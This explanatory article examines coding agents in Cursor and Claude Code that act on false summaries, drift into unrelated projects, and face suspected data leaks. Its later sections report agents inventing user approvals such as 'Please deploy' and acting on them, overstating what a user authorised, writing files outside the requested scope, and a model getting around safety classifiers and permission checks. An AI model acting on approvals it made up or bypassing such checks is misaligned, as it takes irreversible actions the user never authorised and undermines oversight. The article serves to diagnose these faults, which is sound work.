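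The resemblance is limited, because a model can write a sentence like "there is no conversation to summarise" under a heading. Usman's second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, it invented one in all 20 trials. But it never invented a quotation from the customer, and wrote in the free-text field that none was available. Other models were more prone to inventing details, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up the crowd's reaction in 98% of trials even in free prose. It is hard to say how much the template contributed without knowing which model wrote Cursor's summaries.

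Pure invention also doesn't easily explain the autumn reports, in which people with unrelated projects all ended up with the same CSV app. The user who was reverse-engineering a Windows program suspected "some sort of unit test/hardcoded response". Developers often include a worked example in a prompt to show the model what format they want, and a summariser with no conversation to work from might copy it. That would explain why different users got the same project and why it changed between versions, but not the video case, where the project changed on every attempt. Alternatively, the summarisers may all have received nearly the same input, a template and no conversation, and run with so little randomness that they produced nearly the same output. In these threads, Cursor's staff neither confirmed nor ruled out a leftover example.

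The third possible explanation is that the harness stored a real summary of another conversation and loaded it in the wrong place. The Next.js user on version 2.0.69 found the false summary at the start of a new chat and thought it came from a months-old conversation in another folder. One summary served to many people by mistake would also explain the repeated CSV app. However, the Vue user searched Cursor's local storage for the summary and found nothing, so a stored summary could only have come from Cursor's servers.

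Sometimes the unrelated project exists. In *Someone's session output into my computer*, from a version of Cursor built in May 2026, the agent answered a question about an AI function by explaining a file converter. Staff noted that the screenshot showed the file converter on the user's own drive. They first said that context had crossed over from another of the user's chats or an earlier task. When the user insisted they had never worked on such a project in the chat, staff listed open files, the workspace index and the chat history as sources the model could draw on. The user had apparently opened a parent folder containing several projects, so the index alone may explain the answer.

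Staff had better evidence in the June 2026 case, reported in *Chat includes info from an unknown repo*. An agent running Cursor's Composer 2.5 model had built a feature from a plan. When the user asked for a follow-up change, the reply referred to a repository, functions, a database and outside tools that the user, who works alone, had never heard of. The user had noticed the harness summarising the chat just before. Staff looked up the request and reported that the logs contained one account and one session. They concluded that the model had lost its link to the code during summarisation and had made up realistic names.

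Staff observed the account and the session, but they inferred the invention. They didn't publish the summary, so outsiders can't tell whether the made-up repository was already in it or first appeared in the agent's reply. The log check is evidence against a summary loaded from another person's session, though a general test for leaked data needs more than this. The user added that summarisation usually worked well and that the only unusual thing this time was Max mode, which allows a larger context.

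Invention is the better explanation for the 2026 reports, in which the projects varied and staff blamed the model. In the autumn of 2025, some fixed element was probably also involved. The explanation that would best fit those reports is that a summariser received little or no input and copied an example from its prompt. This is a conjecture, which Cursor could settle by publishing the prompt it used at the time.

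### What did Cursor fix?

In March 2026 Cursor's staff began to mention a fix, which is described most specifically in *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*. An agent in Cursor's command-line program had started looking for files from technologies the user didn't have. When the user asked why, it replied that its summary attributed requests to the user, such as one for a function on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service for running code. Staff called this a known issue in which summarisation "makes up context that wasn't actually in the conversation", and wrote that a fix had shipped after the user's version of 27 February. They also said that each conversation is summarised separately, without drawing on other users' data.

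This tells us what Cursor believed it had fixed, but it is less reliable as a diagnosis of that case. The user couldn't find a request ID, and staff said it wasn't needed. Earlier in the thread, staff had blamed Anthropic's Claude Code just as confidently, because the user had given the wrong program's version number.

In other threads, the fix sounds broader and vaguer. In *Extreme topic change upon return to agent conversation* (2026), a user returned after a 15-hour break to a chat about failing software tests, and the agent began discussing a motorcycle animation in another language. Staff replied that the user's version, built on 6 March, predated "the summarization fix" and that updating should help "at least partially". In *Composer 1.5 gathering someone else's context of not related project/repository*, staff told a game developer that Cursor had already deployed a server-side fix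 "for the main known cause", which they didn't name. They also advised updating because the developer's version lacked some related fixes, so Cursor must have changed more than one thing.

The game developer's problem may not have been caused by summarisation. The developer had asked the agent to add a field to one part of the game, but the agent began reasoning about video resolutions and aspect ratios, then repeated the same setting name dozens of times in its output. This looks more like a breakdown in text generation than an agent following a false summary, but staff treated both as the same known issue.

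The reports continued despite any repairs Cursor had made. In *The answer to the question after cursor chat context summarized* (2026), a user with a version built on 8 March described answers that lost the topic after only two exchanges. In the thread *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?*, another user had a version from 10 March, which staff expected to include the recent improvements. This user's agents still abandoned their task lists, even though the list was in a separate file they could reread. Staff had no date for a solution. The case of the unknown repository came more than three months later.

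In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced one set of complaints to a change made on 26 March. The change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the harness clear it on every later turn. The agent carried on working "increasingly without memory of why", and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The post doesn't mention invented projects among the symptoms. That makes sense if the bug deleted only the model's reasoning and left the user's messages in place, since the agent would still have had its task.

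### When the project contradicts the task

An agent with a false summary can still look at the files in its workspace. In the reverse-engineering case, the agent noted in its reasoning that "it seems I'm not in the right workspace" and that the folder was full of program files for analysis. It disregarded this contradiction and, in the next sentence, planned to create app.py, templates and a list of requirements for the Flask app.

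Two other agents stopped to ask the user. The one working on the Next.js website asked whether the user wanted to add a Flask backend to it. After the browser case in October, an agent noted that the summary mentioned a README but the workspace already had several, then asked what the user would like to do and offered "something else entirely" as one option. Neither agent recovered the original request, but the user could correct the mistake with one message and had no stray files to clean up.

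Both of the agents that asked were running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report on the reverse-engineering case doesn't name the model, and the Vue user had seen Sonnet 4.5 follow the false README summary, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The agents may also have had different amounts of the real conversation left.

The kind of task probably matters too. A false summary describing a request for a new Flask app is hard to refute by looking at the project, because an unwritten app has no files. A summary about existing work is easier to check. According to the summary in the Vue user's case, the agent had already written a short Python README, and opening the real file would have exposed the mistake. The agent also has to draw the right conclusion when a check fails. In the AWS Lambda case, the agent kept searching for files that had never existed, and only after the user objected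 did it give the reasonable rule that it should have stopped when nothing in the workspace matched.

The Flutter user proposed a similar rule for the harness, under which the agent should use a summary only as a reference and ask for clarification when the summary contradicts the current context. This would add few interruptions, since a mismatch between the task and the whole project is rare in normal work.

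### Losing the wording through delegation

A request can also change when the main agent paraphrases it for a subagent. *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents* (Kolev, 2026) includes both versions of one such request. Kolev's team had configured a subagent in Cursor to write pull requests the way they wanted. He addressed the subagent by name and typed "that looks great, now let's open PRs for all of these changes".

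The main agent, running Composer 2.5, turned this into a long brief. The brief listed changed files, gave a branch name marked "likely", and prescribed a format for the descriptions. It also told the subagent that "commits and pushes are authorized" and to work through three repositories on its own. Kolev complained that much of the brief was stale or wrong and that it overrode the team's own instructions.

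Cursor's staff replied that the main agent was following its instructions. The delegation tool's instructions call for a highly detailed task description because the subagent "does not have access to the user's message". The staff also wondered whether the model, Composer 2.5, was partly to blame, since it sometimes ignored direct requests. In this case the subagent still received the user's task, and a request to open pull requests can fairly be read as permission to push changes. But the main agent sent its own guesses and the user's decisions in the same message, with little to distinguish them.

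*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect such additions can have in web search, rather than coding. Four models were given questions about several facts at once, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched for everything. In the other, a main agent with no search tool had to pass each part to a second agent, which used the same model with a fresh context. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups scored 0.77 on average. For newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating pair 0.66.

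Part of the drop came from what the main agent added to the question. It had never come across the new book *The Calamity Club*, assumed it was a film, and asked the second agent for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The second agent then searched for a film, and couldn't have spotted the mistake from the message it received. Other faults contributed, including failed page loads that the second agent didn't report. A coding subagent has the advantage of being able to compare its brief with the project's files, but the agent that planned a Flask app in a folder of Windows programs could have done that too.

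## Can an agent abandon a clear request, and how can invention be told from leaked data?

In July 2026 a developer gave Cursor's agent a long prompt for a tween engine, the part of an animation system that works out the frames between two positions. The new project used Flutter, Google's toolkit for mobile apps. The prompt discussed timelines, frame invalidation and performance, and said to put the new files in lib/motion_cursor. According to *Agent hallucinated unrelated trading bot project (created files outside requested scope)*, the agent instead proposed a complete stock-trading bot in Python and wrote files such as broker.py, risk.py and dip_scanner.py into the project. Its output referred to the Windows folder `c:\Users\Administrator\Desktop\trading bot`, although the developer was using a Mac. The project wasn't under version control, so the developer had to remove the files by hand.

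This request was clear, but it is less certain that the agent abandoned it. The harness may have lost the prompt before it reached the model, and a screenshot of the prompt doesn't show what text the model received. Cursor's staff argued from the screenshots because the request ID the developer supplied didn't match the session.

### From a Rust project to a blind-box shop

A second Cursor case from the same month is better documented. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, canardleteer describes using Cursor's command-line agent on a Linux machine to bring a Rust project into line with RFC 9112, the standard for the format of HTTP/1.1 messages. The directive was "Get started on the next wave". The earlier conversation had evidently made this short instruction clear, since the agent began the right work. canardleteer later posted the tool calls from the exported transcript.

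| Transcript line | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 592 | Searched the Rust code and ran its tests |
| 593 | Edited the project's validator and checklist files |
| 594 | Read normalize.rs, another file in the project |
| 595 | Tried to read box-stage.vue under `/Users/pcy/dev/chaowu-uniapp` |
| 596 | Looked for box-stage.vue and for a folder called chouchoule |
| 597 | Tried the same Mac path again |
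| 598 | Tried to list and search folders under `/Users/pcy` |
| 599 | Searched an iCloud folder with a Chinese name that mentions blind-box development |
| 600 | Tried to read two files under `d:\mchat-admin`, a Windows path |
| 601 | Wrote a design document in Chinese for a PHP and UniApp product |

UniApp is a Chinese framework for building mobile apps, and a blind box is a product that customers buy without knowing which item is inside. None of the paths existed on canardleteer's machine, so the tool calls that used them failed.

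The project first appears in the file path of the read call at line 595. The model wrote that path, though this doesn't establish where it got the idea. No user message came between lines 594 and 595. The transcript contains no web search, and the text search at line 599 looked in a place the agent had already named, so the project didn't come from a search result.

This case is better evidence of abandonment than the trading bot, because the agent had understood its task and started on it. But an exported transcript doesn't show the context of each model call, so a summary after line 594 could have omitted the request. canardleteer doesn't mention a summary, though the agent later speculated about one.

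A report from June 2026, *Foreign code in agent response*, partly closes this gap. A Cursor agent began a correct answer about a form in Vue, then switched to a tutorial for a finance app in Next.js. A harness can't summarise a conversation halfway through an answer, so if one model call produced both halves, the model still had the request in its context when it changed the subject. But the user said it felt like "phone wiretapping", and a fault that spliced two answers together in transit would look the same on the user's screen.

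### What Cursor's staff and users disagree about

Staff told canardleteer that there had been no leak and that the model had generated the unrelated content. They hadn't seen the conversation ID, which they asked for only in case the problem happened again. "How do you really know?" canardleteer replied. The output was long and detailed, with a particular person's username and files that fitted together as one product. Staff answered that models can generate very specific names, paths and coherent stories about projects, and that such detail doesn't mean the content came from a customer.

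Staff had made a fuller case against a leak in March, in *Cross-session content leakage*. A Windows user had asked about a serial-port problem and received Mac paths, a stranger's Windows folder and terminal output. The agent had also run some of the foreign commands on the user's machine. Staff traced the request to one host and one user and found no other session mixed in. They also said every foreign path had ended in an error, whereas in a real leak the paths "would have resolved to real files with real data". They argued similarly in the trading-bot thread, where the Mac had saved the whole Windows path as part of each filename, which they said wouldn't happen in a real leak.

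Staff haven't always described the fault the same way, which gives users some reason for doubt. In *Unsolicited Russian / Word Document Output*, a user asked the agent to revert some changes and commit the frontend on a separate branch, and the agent announced in Russian that it was creating a Word document. Staff first called this a known issue in which the agent picks up context "from a different conversation or session". In their next reply, they said the model had generated the text by mistake. They also said all server-side requests had completed normally, but a request can complete normally and still contain the wrong text.

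### Which clues tell the sources apart?

Foreign material can come from at least four sources. The model may invent a project, or it may reproduce text it memorised in training. Another customer's data may leak, either into the model's context or as an answer sent to the wrong person. The material may also come from the user's own files and earlier chats.

A clue is useful only if one source makes it more likely than another does. For invention and a leak, the rule is

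P(invention | clue) / P(leak | clue) = [P(invention) / P(leak)] × [P(clue | invention) / P(clue | leak)].

If the last fraction is close to 1, the clue barely changes the odds. The table gives rough judgements of these probabilities for all four sources; nobody has measured them.

| Clue | Invention | Leak from another customer | Memorised training text | User's own other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
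| The paths fail on the user's machine | Expected | Expected | Expected | Unlikely |
| The names are specific and the files fit together | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The names appear in the user's own files or chats | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
| Long passages match public code older than the model | Unlikely | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| A private detail proves real, such as a working link | Very unlikely | Expected | Possible | Expected |
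| The foreign text is in the model's input before its first foreign step | No | Yes, unless an answer went to the wrong person | No | Yes |

The agents in these cases ran their file tools on the user's own computer, so a read of `/Users/pcy` fails on canardleteer's Linux machine whether the model made pcy up or pcy is a real developer whose conversation had entered the context. The staff's argument works only against a different kind of leak, in which the tool reached the other person's disk. The trading-bot filenames don't show where the path came from either. macOS allows backslashes in filenames, so it would save a Windows path as a filename whether the path was invented, memorised or leaked.

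**Specific names.** canardleteer's "too specific" argument came partly from the agent, which canardleteer had questioned in the same session. The agent wrote that an invented path would contain a generic placeholder instead of pcy, and that random drift usually produces vaguer text. This is a poor account of how models write, because the path to a Mac home folder includes a username, and a model generating such a path will normally fill in a plausible one.

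Detailed text can also come from the system prompt, a source that users don't think of. The blogger noperator asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War and found other text hidden in the page's heading, including a request about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. The request looked like a stranger's prompt, but Anthropic replied that it was one of the example queries its staff had written into the system prompt, which the page was displaying by mistake.

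The mixture of computers in the UniApp case is more informative than the username. The unrelated locations are slight evidence against a leak, although the agent counted them as evidence for one. One person's session is unlikely to include both a Mac home folder and another product on a Windows D: drive, so a leak would have to draw on several sessions, or on one that happened to mention both. A single misdirected answer also doesn't easily explain the whole sequence, because new details kept appearing up to line 601. But once the first foreign path was in the context, the model could continue from it, so the call at line 595 most needs explaining.

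**Memorised text.** In *Mixed or corrupted context in chinese*, staff told lordz that an unrelated Chinese project was "hallucinated training data" and that it came from nobody's actual codebase. Both statements can be true only if the model was recombining what it had learned, because training data includes real people's code. To test for memorisation, someone could search public repositories for distinctive names from the UniApp case, such as BoxLocationQuery, and then compare longer passages. Nobody in canardleteer's thread reports trying this. If the search found nothing, the text could still be invented, leaked, or learned from private code, and a log of the user's session wouldn't reveal training on private code.

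Searching one's own files is easier. In *Composer 2 either hallucinating or sharing from other clients*, a user received a note about limiting browser windows that named the setting GLOBAL_MAX_BROWSER_CONTEXTS. The user reports that the name appeared nowhere in any of their projects' source code, which makes local files an unlikely source. Staff replied that the names matched no one's real codebase but didn't say how they had checked.

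When the same foreign project appears in many unrelated users' sessions, that suggests a shared source, as with the CSV app in the false summaries of 2025. Different projects appearing under the same model suggest a fault in the model. Staff blamed Cursor's Composer models for several of the 2026 cases. lordz found that the word "implement" seemed to trigger the problem in both Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, but doesn't say how many attempts this was based on. A fault that depends on the wording of the request fits invention better than a leak, because a leak should depend on what other customers are doing.

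The link to the model is also less clear than staff suggested. In the trading-bot thread, they recommended avoiding Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, because it can select Composer 2.5 or Composer 2.5 Fast. But in *Cursor Context Corruption on all Requests*, Carlvon1800 was getting responses about unrelated projects on Auto the same month, and the problem seemed to stop after a switch to Composer 2.5 Fast. Changing the model may also send requests to different servers, so even a clear improvement wouldn't prove the model was at fault.

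**Server logs** are the best evidence that Cursor's staff have produced. In the serial-port case, the finance-app case and the June case of the unknown repository, staff found only one user or account in the logs, so Cursor probably did not merge two customers' conversations into one session. The logs are weaker evidence about any shared layer beneath the session.

cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes a confirmed leak involving a shared cache. On 20 March 2023, cancelled requests triggered a bug in ChatGPT's connection to the cache. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and about 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers may have had billing details exposed. A list of the accounts attached to a session could look normal during a fault like this, because the expected account is attached but receives another user's data from the cache.

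For that reason, it helps to record whether the user cancelled a request just before the foreign text appeared. In *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, a Cursor user pressed stop, resubmitted a request about HTML and CSS, and received an answer about YAML, a format for configuration files. The user added that stopping didn't always cause this. A cancellation is a reason to check the logs, but it doesn't prove a leak, because it could also leave the conversation incomplete and so lead the model to invent text.

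An agent's explanation of the error can include useful facts if the agent has looked them up. In the Russian Word-document case, the agent searched the saved transcript, reported that no user message had asked for such a document, and gave the file's location so the user could repeat the search. Its verdict of "context contamination / erroneous model output" was a guess that covered most of the possibilities.

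### When the foreign material is real

The evidence looks very different when the project exists, as in the file-converter case from the previous section. In *Someone's session output into my computer*, the path `d:\project\java\file-converter-service` was on the user's own drive, the reply was in the user's language, and the screen offered to undo changes to files in the workspace. Staff found where the project was but never established how it got into the answer.

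Real material can also cross between one person's sessions. According to *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage*, a Cursor user asked an agent to review a pull request, and the agent posted the review but also replied in an unrelated Slack thread from another of the user's agent sessions. A model is very unlikely to guess a working link to a real conversation, so invention is a poor explanation. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a similar problem, in which the agent read and wrote in other projects' folders. So when staff say that sessions are isolated, it matters whether they mean sessions of different customers or of the same customer.

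An older report about Google's Gemini API is harder to classify. In *2.5 pro just started hallucinating* (2025), shapip describes using Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce structured analyses of technical documents. Given a document about sensors and machine learning, the model returned an analysis of database indexes, query plans and costs. shapip inspected the recorded inputs and found no database material in the prompt or the reference texts supplied with it. A new API key made no difference. Other Gemini models eventually showed the same fault, while GPT-4 variants handled the same prompt correctly.

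The output's topic did not appear in the input, which would normally suggest that the model invented it. But the database document was shapip's own earlier test case, which they had used extensively with the same model, so invention would be quite a coincidence. shapip suspected Google's cache because every prompt began with the same paragraph, and reported that the problem went away after they put a unique application number in the first line.

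This explanation is plausible but unproved. A cache of this kind should reuse only the computation for the opening text that two prompts share, so it would have taken a bug to bring in the rest of an old document, and nobody in the thread confirmed one. Changing the first line also changes the prompt, which might have helped for another reason. The report does show that the user's own checks were limited, because shapip's recordings captured what the application had sent, and the model may have received something else.

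The most serious recent suspicion of a leak arose on 5 June 2026, when developers reported that Claude's API was returning answers to other people's prompts. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), described a screenshot in which Claude was writing an article about sport in Colombia that the user hadn't asked for. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026) points out that Anthropic's incident report mentioned only elevated errors across five models and didn't describe any exposure of customer data.

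cside, which sells security monitoring, considers the reports consistent with a leak but says that Anthropic hasn't confirmed one. The timing is suggestive, since faults in shared systems often appear when those systems are under strain. But an unexpected article about sport is also something a model could invent. Much better evidence would be a second customer who recognised the article as the one they had requested, and neither cside nor 新智元 mentions such a person.

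### Where the July cases stand

The best explanation for the trading bot is that the agent invented it, perhaps reproducing a good deal of memorized code. The file names are generic, Administrator is a standard Windows account name, and nothing in the report looks private. The filename argument that staff called proof adds almost no further support.

The UniApp case is less settled. Invention still seems more likely than a leak, because the paths came from incompatible computers and Composer models had shown similar faults for months. But staff haven't published even the basic account check they made in other cases. After canardleteer posted the tool calls, they filed a ticket. canardleteer later wrote that staff had sent them no ticket number, and that they hadn't received the acknowledgement promised within five business days from a second Cursor address. Neither July thread contains a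 later finding.

The exact input to the model call at line 595 would show whether the UniApp project was already in the context. canardleteer gave staff the conversation and request IDs needed to look for that input. Cursor may not have kept it, because canardleteer had data sharing switched off and staff usually ask users to turn privacy mode off before reproducing a fault.

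## Can an agent invent the user's instructions as well?

No message in the transcript told canardleteer's agent to switch from its Rust project to UniApp. In other cases, the agent writes the instruction itself. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude Code to preview an article on his computer and list its five worst typos or errors. The agent listed five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It mistook this for a message from Dwyer and published the draft without correcting the errors. When he asked about it, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

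### How a model can write the user's part

A language model learns from text that contains both sides of many conversations, so it can predict a user's next message as well as an assistant's answer. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) uses this as a test of chat models. The researchers give a model *M* a user's query *q* and an assistant's answer *a*, add the marker that opens a user's turn, and let the model continue:

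u ~ M( · | q, a, user marker)

They then ask whether the generated message *u* could be a reaction to the content of the assistant's answer *a*. In one version of the test, the answer comes from a real conversation. In the other, the model writes both the answer and the user's response. Claude Code also wrote both sides of the exchange about Dwyer's typos, without being asked to.

Developers don't usually train assistants to write the user's messages, but any collection of chats contains the data needed to do so. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used real conversations to train a model that plays the user. Each conversation of K turns became K + 1 training examples. In each example, the model received the conversation so far and a rough description of what the user wanted, and learned to produce the user's next message or, after the assistant's last answer, a marker that ends the conversation.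 A coding agent has only its context and no such description, so if it writes the user's next message, it can only write what a user would be likely to say at that point.

Role markers and stop rules normally prevent this. A chat model learns to finish its answer with a special "end-of-turn" token. The software running the model stops generating when that token appears, and the harness waits for the user. When the user replies, the harness adds the marker that opens a user's turn, followed by the user's words.

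These protections have a gap, because a model can also imitate a role marker in ordinary characters. If it writes "Human:" followed by a sentence, a stop rule that looks only for the special token won't trigger, and the model will keep generating. The harness still records the text under the assistant's role, but the model doesn't always take that label into account when it predicts what comes next.

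### From a likely reply to an action

A comment on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, includes an excerpt that shows most of the sequence. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, had finished some work and asked whether to commit it (record it in the project's version history) and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The display showed the turn as finished after 37 seconds, so the model had stopped where it should.

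Then a notice appeared that a subagent had completed an experiment. A notice like this can start a new model call, and the context for that call contained an unanswered question to the user. The model wrote the answer itself, "Yes, please commit," and added that a setting called double-rl should be the default from then on. The agent started reading a file, but the user interrupted it and wrote that they hadn't typed that message. Claude agreed that the message "wasn't yours" and made no changes.

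The chance that an agent acts on an approval it made up is

P(writes the approval) × P(acts | the approval is in the context).

The second factor is probably high, since developers train these models to follow instructions and the agent has just proposed the action. Even a rare mistake about whose turn it is can therefore cause a real commit or deployment, unless the harness or the user blocks the tool call. Dwyer had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so nothing blocked the tool call in his case.

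Dwyer reports a second case, in which the invented message ended the work early. The agent had failed to find all the cheap flights he wanted. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered as Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!" In the same made-up reply, it praised a fare of $875 from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and said he would check the Paris route by hand.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collects two more. A user called nathell saw Claude ask "Shall I commit this progress?" and take its own reply as consent. By nathell's account, several background commands had just finished, much as in the LessWrong comment. In the other case, from Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and attributed the instruction to the user. (An H100 is an Nvidia chip for running AI models, which people often rent by the hour.)

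The LessWrong post itself is about agents that worked alone for long periods. Two users had set Claude Code to monitor training runs in a loop. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. The users saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They don't report how many checks went normally.

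### Invented approvals and invented requests

Most of these messages are invented approvals, which let existing work go ahead, rather than invented requests, which start new work. "Please deploy" is a borderline case, because Dwyer had asked only for a preview and a list of errors, but it still concerned the same article. The training monitors changed how they did a job they really had.

The clearest invented request comes from a 2025 Hacker News comment by DonHopkins, who was using Cursor with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After its answers, the agent kept adding messages written as if he had sent them, inside visible tags containing the word "user". Many were praise, and one was just "good". Others proposed the next step, such as making a collection show its cover image once the image had loaded. He writes that the agent regularly responded to this imaginary input. Once it began building a level-of-detail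 system, the part of a graphics program that usually simplifies distant objects, and he interrupted it before it could produce a lot of code he didn't want.

DonHopkins had left a placeholder for that system in the project, so the idea probably came from his files, although nothing in them asked the agent to build it yet. He doesn't quote the made-up message that prompted the agent, so the link between that message and what the agent did rests on his account.

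He also tried to make his messages recognisable by saying that only text in capitals would count as his. The agent agreed, and then generated a user message in capitals: "I LIED, ACTUALLY ONLY LOWERCASE FROM NOW ON." A convention stated in the conversation can't identify the user, because the model can imitate it as easily as any other text.

One reason approvals are more common is that agents tend to finish by asking whether to proceed, and users nearly always agree. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. A model that predicts the user's reply will therefore usually predict a yes. Reporting may also skew how common each kind of invented instruction appears. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad, and an invented "good" is easy to overlook.

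A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the more worrying possibility that an agent could make up a user's permission to skip a difficult test, so that obeying the user no longer conflicts with getting a high score. The reported cases provide little support for this. "Please deploy" and "That's enough" let the agent finish sooner, but an ordinary prediction of what a satisfied user types could produce the same messages. The insults and complaints that DonHopkins's agent wrote to itself didn't bring it any closer to finishing.

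Each quoted message concerns the article, flights, training run or cover images already under discussion. Invented user messages can therefore explain why an agent goes too far within a project much better than why it starts an unrelated project, such as a stock-trading bot, while working on an animation engine.

### Harness or model?

Dwyer's first explanation was that Claude Code labelled the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why the agent confidently attributed them to him. After his April article reached the top of Hacker News, he added that several readers doubted this because people had seen similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website.

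Mislabelling also doesn't easily explain the wording. A model doesn't normally thank the assistant or promise to check a flight by hand in its reasoning. A harness can mislabel a message, but something has to write the message first, and these messages were too specific to be fixed text in the software.

Messages from other sources do sometimes get labelled as the user's, though, which can make it harder for the model to tell who sent them. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats a message under the user's role as coming from the end user. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's program files from April 2026, *source dump of claude code*, contains a mode in which subagents' results also arrive under the user's role. According to the mode's instructions, these results "look like user messages but are not", and the model should recognise them by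 an opening tag. The mode is optional, so this doesn't establish what happened in Dwyer's sessions. Claude Code also used to treat deliveries from scheduled tasks as keyboard input. Anthropic has fixed this, and the deliveries can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode.

A fault in the harness alone looks different. In February 2026, timvisher-dd (2026) traced one in software that connects Claude to other programs. When a background command finished, the model produced an extra turn about it, which stayed in a queue. When the user then typed "yes", they got that queued turn instead of a response to their approval. Neither the user nor the model made up a message. The approval was real, but the software failed to match it with the right response.

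The best-documented case involves both the harness and the model. In May 2026, a Cursor user running Opus 4.7 reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent had offered options A, B and C. Then a message appeared reading "我选B" ("I choose B"), with "Human:", a date and a time. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent treated it as the user's choice. Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The harness sometimes added "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off" after a complete answer, which made the model generate more. The model also repeated the tags that Cursor puts around real messages, and Cursor didn't neutralise them, so its output could look like a message from the user. Staff wrote that the two faults together had created a loop of repeated requests.

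This explains the text's form well, since the same tags and timestamps had surrounded every genuine message the model received. It doesn't explain why the model wrote a user's reply at all when it could have stopped again or asked what to continue. Models do sometimes make up missing input. *What Claude Saw Below* describes Claude Opus 5 answering questions nobody had asked after receiving a prompt that broke off.

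The third explanation is that models lose track of who said what late in a long conversation. Dwyer's update mentions a pattern of cases near the context limit, a range users call the "Dumb Zone". This explanation is plausible, but long sessions also have more opportunities for the error. Suppose the chance of a made-up message is 1 in 1,000 at every turn, however full the context is. A session of 50 turns then has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a session of 500 turns about 39%. Users would associate the problem with long sessions even if length had no effect on the rate per turn. A test of the explanation would have to compare that rate in nearly empty and nearly full contexts.

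The raw input and output of each model call could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the model's output contains | What the next call's input contains |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels text | The words as reasoning or as a subagent's result, or not at all | The words under the user's role, though the user sent nothing |
| The model doesn't stop | An answer and then a user's reply, with no effective stop between them | Both under the assistant's role, unless the harness also mislabels them |
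| The model loses track of speakers | An action based on an instruction the user never gave | Correct labels throughout, with the error more frequent per turn as the context fills |

The commit case from LessWrong doesn't fit any row neatly. The model had apparently stopped after its question, and the made-up approval came at the start of a new output after the notice. This suggests that the harness triggered the new output and the model then wrote as the user instead of as itself. The same combination would explain nathell's case. For Dwyer's typos, no published log shows whether another event came between the list and "Please deploy", though he thought Claude was using more subagents at the time.

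### What Anthropic has acknowledged

Anthropic comes closest to an explanation in one line of a Claude Code release note. According to that line, notices about background tasks now include a reminder that the user hasn't typed anything, so that the agent won't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* dates the release to around 7–8 July 2026. The change closely matches the two commit cases and confirms that Anthropic considered made-up approvals a real problem. Anthropic doesn't say in the note what produced them or how often. The model may also ignore the reminder and still write an approval.

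The fault that Anthropic reported in April, in which Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning, is at most a partial explanation. It was active from 26 March to 10 April, a period that includes the commit case at the end of March but not Dwyer's cases in January. DonHopkins was using a different harness the year before.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than previous ones to "hallucinate inputs". That could include made-up user messages, files or tool results, and the statement gives no rate for any of them. The card also describes rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, which an agent can do by exaggerating a real message without inventing a new one. Cursor's staff have been more specific about the mechanism, but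 in their last reply on the May case they were still tracking the fake "Human:" messages and had no date for a fix.

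## Why do invented projects often look like tutorials?

Several of the projects Cursor's agents made up would suit a beginners' programming course: a to-do list, a blog with a like button, and a small Flask service with a login. The usual explanation is that models learn from many such projects, so a model given little other information tends to produce one. Writing this explanation as a short formula makes it more precise and makes it possible to identify the cases it can't cover.

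### How the prior and the request combine

P(task | context) ∝ P(context | task) × P(task)

The left side is the probability of a task given the context, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(task) is the prior. P(context | task) measures fit, or how likely this text would be if the user wanted that task. To compare two tasks, we divide the product for one by the product for the other.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a Flask app has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and an animation engine in Dart, the language used for Flutter apps, has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

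| What the model has received | How well it fits the two tasks | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No evidence | 10,000 to 1 for the Flask app |
| "Continue" | Equally well | 10,000 to 1 for the Flask app |
| A detailed prompt for the engine | 100 million times better for the engine | 10,000 to 1 for the engine |

A detailed prompt can quickly reach a factor of 100 million. Suppose it mentions eight things, such as timelines, frames and the path of a Dart file, and each is ten times as likely in a request for an animation engine as in a request for a Flask app. If the eight details are independent, their factors multiply to 10⁸. A real prompt would need more than eight because real details overlap, and a user who mentions timelines will probably mention frames too.

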